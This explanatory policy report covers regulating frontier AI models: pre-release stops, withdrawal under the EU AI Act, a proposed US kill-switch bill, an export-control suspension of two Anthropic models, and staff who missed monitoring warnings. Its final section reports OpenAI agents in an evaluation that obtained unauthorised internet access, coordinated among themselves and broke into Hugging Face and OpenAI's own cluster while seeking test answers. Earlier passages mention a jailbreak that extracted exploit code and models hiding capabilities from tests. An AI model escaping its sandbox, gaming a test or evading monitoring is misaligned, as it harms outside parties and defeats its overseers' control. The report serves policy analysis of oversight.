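# Preventing dangerous AI models before deployment or withdrawing them afterwards

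## At what points can a dangerous AI model be stopped?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. This learning process, called training, produces a large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model to produce output, which is called inference.

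The debate over stopping dangerous AI models concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computing used to train them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of what would make one dangerous. It might let a non-expert design a biological or chemical weapon, give attackers new ways into computer systems, produce disinformation tailored to each reader, or evade human control through deception. The last danger is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's or operator's intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop.

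A government can intervene against a dangerous AI model at different points. A development ban prohibits anyone from creating the model. A rule requiring approval before release lets a developer build the model but not offer it to others until an authority agrees. An emergency order restricts or stops a particular model because of a serious risk or incident. The order may require withdrawal, which means the company stops offering the model, or recall, which means the company also takes the model back from people who already have it or disables it for them. One argument against waiting for an emergency order is that a company can close its service and still have the file containing the model's weights.

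### From chips to storage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, divides development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a model already in use. Developers move back and forth between these stages, so they don't always happen in order.

Before training a model, a developer buys or rents specialised chips, and gathers and cleans text, images and code from across the internet. No weights exist yet to steal or misuse, so a regulator can act only on the inputs, by limiting who may buy the chips or by forbidding training on certain material, such as instructions for making pathogens.

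Pre-training comes next and takes the largest share of the compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months to produce the model's weights. The developer holds the weights, though sometimes on a cloud company's machines. A regulator could require a licence for runs above a certain size, cap their size, or order a developer to delay a run. Laws measure training compute in operations, for example 10^26. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, chose to move pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay is meant to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions. Smaller experiments continue during the delay.

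Pretraining produces a base model that still needs shaping. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples and rewards good answers, which takes less compute but a great deal of human labour. This changes the weights, but the developer still holds them. A regulator could license post-training too, although a compute threshold high enough to single out giant runs will miss much of it. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes custody harder to define. A rival can reproduce much of a model's ability by sending it questions and training on the answers, without access to its weights. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

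Developers test a model as they tune it, and this is the first stage at which a regulator could examine a working model. The regulator could require particular tests and forbid the next step if the model fails. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work after finding that its coming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No law required the pause, so OpenAI decided for itself how to respond to the finding.

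A company's staff may use a model well before the public can. This internal deployment can include research on the model's successor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it had a model, Mythos, that was too powerful for public release. A regulator could forbid internal deployment until the developer has assessed the risk, or require a wait before the model helps build its successor. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment is disputed, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments on both sides.

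The two main forms of release are closed and open-weight. Users of a closed model send requests to servers that the developer or a partner runs, and the weights stay on those servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access between fully closed and fully open, but custody of the weights depends only on whether users can download them. A regulator could forbid release altogether, permit only closed access, or restrict the first users to a small group. OpenAI and Anthropic already give some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

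Withdrawal, which also has a specific legal meaning, shuts down the service but does not delete the model file. Any copy that survives, with the developer or anyone else, is a retained copy. Some developers keep copies as a matter of policy. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. One stated aim is to be able to offer old models again. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company retires models because serving many at once is expensive, not because they are dangerous, but the promise contains no exception for a model that proves dangerous. A regulator who wants the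 file gone has to order its deletion separately, including any backups. Alternatively, the regulator could forbid the developer to run the stored copy or set security rules for keeping it.

### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

Withdrawing an AI model's weights is different from recalling a car or a drug. Copying weights leaves the original intact, the copy works exactly as well, and neither wears out with use. A car recall covers a countable number of cars, each in one place, and repairing a car removes the danger. A withdrawn drug runs out because patients use up the pills and only a factory can make more.

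A closed model is in one respect easier to recall than a car, because its host can change it for every user at once, while a carmaker has to wait for owners to bring their cars in. Cutting off customers is therefore easy, but dealing with copies of the model that customers never held is harder.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the first copy of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The price of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, according to *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart using data up to July 2026 from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for its released models. Most of the rest paid for finding out what works, and a competitor who can see what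 worked may avoid much of that expense.

The second copy costs almost nothing. Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights, and store each in one byte:

- 10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte, which is 8 × 10^12 bits.
- A 10-gigabit line carries 10^10 bits a second.
- 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

Real model files are about this size. Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is 958.52 gigabytes (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, a bit more than half a byte per parameter, and the same line would transfer it in about 21 minutes. Seven providers were already selling access to K3 through a single marketplace when *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) noted the release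 of its weights.

The transfer takes thirteen minutes only if a fast connection runs at full speed and nobody is monitoring it. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits a second, it takes about 22 hours, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Whoever holds a copy also needs machines to run it on, but may not need many. Willison relayed a report from the software developer Awni Hannun that a compressed Kimi K2 ran at a usable speed on two Apple computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

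### The argument for stopping a model early

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Withdrawal ends public access to a model.
2. It leaves copies of the weights, with the developer and perhaps with others.
3. Someone can run such a copy, steal it or use it to build a successor.
4. Nobody can undo some of the harms that result.
5. So governments must stop some models earlier: before release, before internal use or before training.

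Premises 1 and 2 are both factual claims. Premise 1 is true of closed models but false of open-weight ones, because downloaded copies keep working after the official source disappears. Premise 2 describes a usual practice, which could change. A developer could delete its files, and a government could order it to and send inspectors, but neither can do much about copies other people have downloaded.

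Premise 3 is true as a statement of what is possible. How much it should worry anyone depends on the kind of danger.

If the danger is misuse by customers, such as criminals getting effective help with cyberattacks from a closed model, withdrawing the model removes most of the danger. The criminals lose access, and the model file harms no one while it sits in the developer's storage. However, the criminals keep whatever the model has already written for them.

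A model can be stolen before its release or after its withdrawal, because the file containing its weights exists at both times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a careful state thief would leave no public record. For now, the expectation that weights will be stolen is a forecast based mainly on what has happened to other valuable digital property.

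A model poses a risk of loss of control only while it is running. If a company withdraws a model from customers but keeps using it to work on the company's own code, the risk remains. It may even be greater, since developers sometimes run models internally with protections off. The Anthropic incidents that Axios reported in September 2026 involved models running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test.

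Premise 4 also varies with the danger. A company can reset leaked passwords, while nobody can call back a pathogen.

Even if all four premises hold, the "must" in the conclusion needs two more. Someone has to be able to tell early enough which models are dangerous, and the harm avoided has to outweigh what people lose by not having the model. The first is harder to satisfy. Anderljung and colleagues observed that particular abilities can improve suddenly during training, and that users keep finding new ones after release. These are reasons for caution, but equally reasons to expect a regulator to ban the wrong models. The argument therefore supports a stop before release more firmly than a stop before training, when there is no model to test. Only the risk of theft, or of trouble inside the company, justifies a stop earlier than release.

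### Early versions of the argument

A 2023 white paper by Anderljung and 23 co-authors, from universities, think tanks and companies that included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, named three problems: dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and models proliferate. On proliferation, the paper made a point that is central to much of the later debate: "Importantly, theft is feasible before deployment."

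The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" concluded that licensing only deployment, as with drug approval, might be inadequate for three reasons. A model can be stolen or leaked before its release. Developers use models internally and on a small scale first, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company may not intend to release some models at all, but use them to make other things that it sells. As precedents for licensing development, the paper cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them in the United States, and the US register of people who hold dangerous pathogens. It said that licensing suited only the highest-risk activities, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

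*4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, by the campaign group PauseAI, ranks possible rules by how early they apply, on the principle that later intervention means higher risk.

| Level | What the rules cover | Example | What remains possible, according to PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usage | A ban on dangerous instructions to models | Any of potentially millions of users may disobey |
| 2 | Deployment | A ban on releasing models with dangerous capabilities | Dangerous training runs, with accidents and leaks inside the laboratory |
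| 3 | Training runs | A licence, a size ceiling, or proof of safety before training | Chips and algorithms still spread, so safety depends on developers obeying |
| 4 | Hardware and algorithms | Limits on the distribution of chips | It names no gap and calls this the best protection |

PauseAI concludes that the first two levels give little protection against existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival. This follows from its scheme for theft and loss of control, but not for misuse by customers, because a rule at level 2 keeps a closed model away from them. Level 4 also has a weakness, because PauseAI counts on a centralised supply of costly chips, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes advances in spreading training over many sites that make developers less dependent on large central facilities.

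*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article by David Janků for the Centre for Future Generations, calls testing before deployment necessary but not sufficient. This is partly because dangerous behaviour may appear only in real use, a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, and later modification can remove safeguards for as little as $200. But if tests are that unreliable, a regulator will find it even harder to judge a model that does not exist yet. Janků's answer is to define in advance which types of system are too risky to develop, such as agents that plan over long periods, and to require safety guarantees before work begins.

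The rest of Janků's case concerns dangerous models that a laboratory keeps but does not release. A laboratory may build such a model by accident, or on purpose to study it, and someone may then steal it or deploy it by mistake. Janků writes that this has already happened, with Meta's model LLaMA in 2023, but the example fits poorly because Meta had not decided to keep the model in the laboratory. It was giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the file on several websites, as Anderljung and colleagues recorded. LLaMA does show how quickly a model can spread once outsiders have it.

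By late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for powers to intervene at nearly every one of these stages. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for American legislation. He wants compulsory risk assessment when a company starts training a frontier model and again when it starts using one internally, according to Mynavi News, and an authority able to block internal training and internal use as well as release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successor; Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

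## What does withdrawing a model from the market leave behind?

Most of the powers that Amodei wants American authorities to have do not exist yet, but the power to take a model off the market does, at least in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), has been able to ask a company to withdraw a model under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A bill in the US Congress would create a comparable emergency power in the United States. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer. None of these measures requires anybody to delete the weights, and the American bill would require the company to keep them.

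### What the European Commission can ask for

The power comes from *Article 93* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider, meaning the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, to do any of the following:

- comply with its basic duties, such as documenting the model;
- reduce a systemic risk, which is a risk that comes with the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU;
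- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Under *Article 101*, also in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, as Christoph calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The company first gets a chance to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Neither article lets the Commission switch off a model itself, so it depends on the company to do that.

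### Withdrawal without deletion

*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, defines withdrawal as "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from reaching the market. Recall applies to systems that deployers, the organisations using them, already have. It covers any measure aimed at "the return to the provider" of such a system, at taking it out of service or at disabling its use. A comparison with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the amendments of July 2026 changed neither definition.

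Both definitions concern AI systems, while Article 93 concerns models. Under the Act, a system is a working product such as a chatbot, and a model is a component that a company builds into it. Article 3 doesn't define withdrawing or recalling a model, so a lawyer has to apply the existing definitions by analogy. A court would probably do the same, because otherwise withdrawal and recall, two of the strongest measures in Article 93, would have no settled meaning.

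The analogy works well enough for withdrawal. But "the market" in these definitions is the EU's market, so a company could fully comply with the request and still sell the same model in the United States.

Recall fits less well, because users of a closed model have nothing to return, so a recall can only mean cutting off their access. Users of an open-weight model could send the file back and still have it. Even if every user deleted the file, the provider would keep its own copy, and the definition treats the provider as the proper place for a recalled system. Because the definition includes the words "aiming to", a provider that asked everyone to delete an open-weight model and got few replies could still argue that it had carried out a recall.

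So neither withdrawal nor recall requires anyone to delete anything. The Commission might still be able to seek deletion under Article 93. The article doesn't list the steps the Commission may request to reduce a systemic risk, so it could argue that they include destroying a model's weights or locking them away. It would have to evaluate the model first. The company would surely reply that a milder measure, such as better security for the weights, would be enough. No court has ruled on the argument.

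The Act still covers a withdrawn model to some extent. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development "before they are placed on the market", and a model that has been on the market no longer fits that exception. How far the Act applies to a company's internal use of its models is a wider dispute.

### Four months of questions

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has several powers short of withdrawal. Christoph describes them as designed to escalate from documents to testing to measures, though the legal text is less strict about the order.

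| Power | What the AI Office may do | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Ask for documents and information | Nothing |
| Article 92 | Test the model, with access to it and to source code | Earlier answers prove insufficient, or a panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk |
| Article 93, risk reduction | Request steps against a systemic risk | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" |
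| Article 93, withdrawal | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | No evaluation, but the request must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Article 101 | Fine the company | Preliminary findings, and a chance for the company to respond |

Oddly, the Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it asks the company to take the model off the market. That could help in an emergency, because testing takes time. In an ordinary case, a court would probably want to know why the Commission had skipped the milder step. The Commission can choose to hold a formal discussion with the company first, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the company offers commitments in that discussion, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

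In practice, the AI Office begins by talking informally with companies, which is its "first tool of choice" according to the European Commission's official Q&A page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient. It also has less power over older models for now, because companies that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

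The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

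On 11 September, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised recall over particular incidents before. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped their test environments, including the ones that broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first step is always a request for information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves did not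 always know what their agents were doing.

By early December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also reports that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission therefore appears not to have used its power to request a withdrawal. It could move faster in an emergency, since Article 93 sets no waiting period, but it would first have to learn of the danger, and Virkkunen's remarks suggest that it may do so late.

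### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from California, put forward a bill aimed more directly at emergencies. Under Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, would require large AI companies to be able to:

- stop inference;
- cut off users' access;
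- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the technology down.

Stopping inference is the most important of these for the argument about retained copies, because it would also end the company's own use of the model. On a natural reading, an order under the bill could therefore restrict the company's own use more than a European withdrawal would. The bill does not define the difference between shutting a model down and stopping inference, but shutdown cannot mean deletion, because the company has to preserve the weights.

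A company comes under the bill only if it meets every one of these tests:

- The AI system took more than $100 million worth of compute to develop, at US cloud prices.
- The company offers it to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- The company and its affiliates took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

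The compute test should catch the leading models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The other two tests would miss some dangerous models. The bill would not cover a company that builds a powerful model and uses it only internally, because it offers nothing to third parties. A young company with a very capable model and few customers would fail the revenue test, and so might an established company with a new model. If "such technology" means the particular model, a model released this year earned nothing last year. A developer that only posts weights for download may not count as providing a hosted service.

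The Secretary could fix some of this, since the bill would have the Secretary update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how companies make their weights available. The gap for open weights is also partly sensible, because the developer can't shut down copies that others have downloaded.

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term covers loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment of the AI's abilities or actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It excludes anything that happens in structured testing. An escape from a test, like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, would therefore lead to a dispute over whether the exclusion still applies once the model is outside the test.

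The government can use the emergency power only after an incident has occurred, which limits how early it can step in. A strength of the bill is that the government can act on sabotage or concealment before anyone is hurt, but a test showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen is not enough to use the power.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, either penalty could exceed everything it earns from the technology. The largest developers might tolerate a $20 million daily penalty for a few days, but the Secretary could also inspect their premises to verify compliance and ask the Attorney General to go to court.

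### Smaller steps than a shutdown

The bill would also have the Secretary consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", under which a company would prepare a range of responses and choose one to match the severity and urgency of the risk. The company could slow the model down, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These steps would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk, so a company could take them before any incident.

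The idea goes back to *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Since checks before release might sometimes fail, they drew on how cybersecurity teams plan for break-ins. They argued that a developer should keep control over access to its model, have a dedicated team prepare corrections, and warn business customers in advance that it may have to use them. They excluded open-weight models, whose developers cannot enforce such corrections.

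The main argument for smaller steps is that people will take them sooner. If the only option is to cut off everyone who relies on a model, a company will wait until the evidence is overwhelming, and so will an official who fears the blame. Disabling one feature is less disruptive, so they can do it on weaker evidence. However, somebody has to know which feature is dangerous. That may be clear enough with a leaked technique for writing malware, but a model that hides its abilities could be dangerous in ways nobody has listed.

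### Why a shutdown order would preserve the weights

Lieu's bill would require the company to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the model did, after an emergency order. Deleting the model at once would be a mistake for several reasons, even if it had just caused ten deaths.

A withdrawn model's weights are useful to investigators. Records show what happened on one occasion, but with the weights investigators can run the model again in a sealed environment and change one thing at a time to find out what triggers the dangerous behaviour. They can also check whether the company's other models have the same fault, which matters a good deal if the company built them from the same starting point. A company with something to hide might therefore want to delete the weights.

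The company also needs the weights to be preserved in case it wins an appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. No reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A petition to the Secretary would not suspend the order. If the company had to delete the weights in the meantime, it could restore the model after winning in court only by paying the full cost of training it again.

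Finally, officials make mistakes, and some services that depend on a model may be important. Officials can issue an order sooner if they can reverse it. If every order destroyed the model, the government would need far stronger evidence before acting and would act less often.

These reasons justify keeping a copy under guard for a time, but not leaving it on the company's ordinary systems permanently. The bill sets no end date for the duty to preserve, no security standard for the stored file and no limit on who may open it. Congress could add all three without giving up any of the benefits. For instance, it could require the company to seal one copy for investigators and delete the rest, with a decision on whether to keep the last copy made when the appeals are over.

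### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest real test so far, which came from neither of these laws, involved two versions of one underlying model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

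Anthropic received an order from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable and Mythos, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By 12:25 a.m. the next day, Kahn (2026) was reporting in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had cut off all users, so the withdrawal took about seven hours at most.

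The government had not asked for a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including American customers, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The order applies even inside Anthropic's own offices because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export, even if the person never leaves the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

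### The reason for the order, and the dispute over it

The letter gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the weakness.

When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same weaknesses. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. If those results are right, the order removed almost no dangerous ability from the market. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, and an order to Anthropic doesn't restrict it.

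Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government may have known more than it told the company. But Anthropic reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The department could easily have contradicted this if it were untrue.

Anthropic also objected more broadly to the standard for a recall. It argued that no developer can make a model proof against every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process based on statute and technical facts.

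Outsiders disagreed about the government's motive. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kahn reported that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. When an emergency power has no published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell a justified order from a vindictive one, and the company has no clear test to meet to get its model back.

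The *AI Kill Switch Act* does have criteria, and the June order would not have met them, judging by the public facts. Nobody had died, no large losses had been reported, and the model had not escaped anyone's control. People who think the order was an overreaction will see this as a strength of the bill, while those who would rather act on the first sign of a dangerous ability will see it as a defect.

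### The return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

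The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Anthropic says it will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and compute for joint research.

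The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI program that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. It also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. Within days, some users were complaining of worse results on basic biology questions and coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

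These remedies are the kind O'Brien, Ee and Williams had in mind: a limit on one ability, an older model as a fallback, and access for vetted organisations first. The government reached them only after taking the most drastic step. If it had asked for the classifier on 12 June, customers might have lost one function instead of the whole model. But Anthropic needed time to train the classifier, and leaving the model open until then could have done serious damage if the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared. A short suspension to find out how bad it was is defensible, but an 18-day suspension is harder to defend if Anthropic's tests are right that anyone could have got the same results from weaker models.

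The government soon began to step in earlier. It asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), published on the day Fable 5 returned.

### What happened to the model during the suspension

Anthropic does not mention the weights, or whether its American employees kept using the models, in its statement of 12 June or its account of 30 June, but some of this can be inferred.

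Anthropic still had the weights of Mythos 5 after the order. Some customers regained access two weeks later, which was too soon for Anthropic to have retrained the model from scratch. Anthropic also had no reason to delete the weights, since it was trying to restore access as soon as possible.

Somebody very probably also ran the model during the suspension. Anthropic measured how often the new classifier stopped the Amazon technique, and described what the model might reveal when the classifier failed to stop it. Government researchers tested the new safeguards too. All of this would be hard to do properly without the model. This is also the best practical argument for keeping a suspended model, because without a running copy Anthropic would have struggled to show that it had fixed the problem.

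As Anthropic describes it, the order covered only foreign nationals, so American employees could lawfully have used Mythos 5 throughout, including to work on its successor. The reason for the public shutdown did not apply inside the company, because Anthropic could check the nationality of its own staff much more easily than that of hundreds of millions of customers.

Customers could also reach Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' machines may have held copies of its weights. A withdrawal has to cover every copy. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to confirm that no provider was still passing their requests to the suspended models through another platform.

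Users also kept three days' worth of the model's output. Anthropic could at least look for abuse afterwards, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

The June suspension is good evidence that acting after deployment can work against misuse by customers. In one evening, Anthropic cut off a model with hundreds of millions of users. It then repaired the model's safeguards and brought it back, which was possible only because it still had the weights. This was an easy test because Anthropic obeyed at once and there were no downloaded copies to track down.

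The suspension did little to prevent theft or loss of control, because the file still existed and the order left American employees free to run it on the company's own systems.

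## Can a model do harm without being released, and does the law reach it?

On 21 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 returned to the market, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. Withdrawal could not have stopped that prototype, because it was never on the market.

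### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks. OpenAI believed it had also cut them off from the internet, but the agents got online through weaknesses in its own systems. They then searched for the answers to the test, which led them to Hugging Face.

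The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, starts more than two months before the disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI server |
| 26 May | An agent gets internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 4–8 July | Heavy activity by agents crashes the server; OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to wipe the messages, and resumes its tests |
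| 8 July | Agents get online again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shares them |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through several of its systems |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the tests |
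| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, notifies the company and tells the public |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion first, using its own AI-based monitoring. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack.

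The agents got into some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and took several credentials that its services use. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a more exact account of the customer data: five datasets, apparently containing test problems and solutions, and some technical records of search queries. The agents also used logins they had found for four accounts at other online services, and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal.

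About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which draws on an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers at Hugging Face, from which much of the AI industry downloads its models. The damage was modest for an attack of that size, mainly because the agents were after test answers and because Hugging Face noticed them.

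Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, and the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI attributes much of their behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed a very large amount of reasoning kept trying and moved on to riskier methods. Some noted in their written reasoning that they were attacking a company outside the task, and a few took no part, but others carried on after another agent posted the word "GO".

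### The private version was the more dangerous one

Two of OpenAI's findings matter for the debate over retained copies. First, the internal setting made the models far more dangerous. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the software and instructions that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to compromise infrastructure was more than 100 times lower in some comparisons. Second, OpenAI had an automated system for reading agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI found that the system, in its current form, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

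The other finding is that company staff saw signs of trouble but did not understand them. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call judged that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the server crash on 5 July did not know how significant the messages and internet access were.

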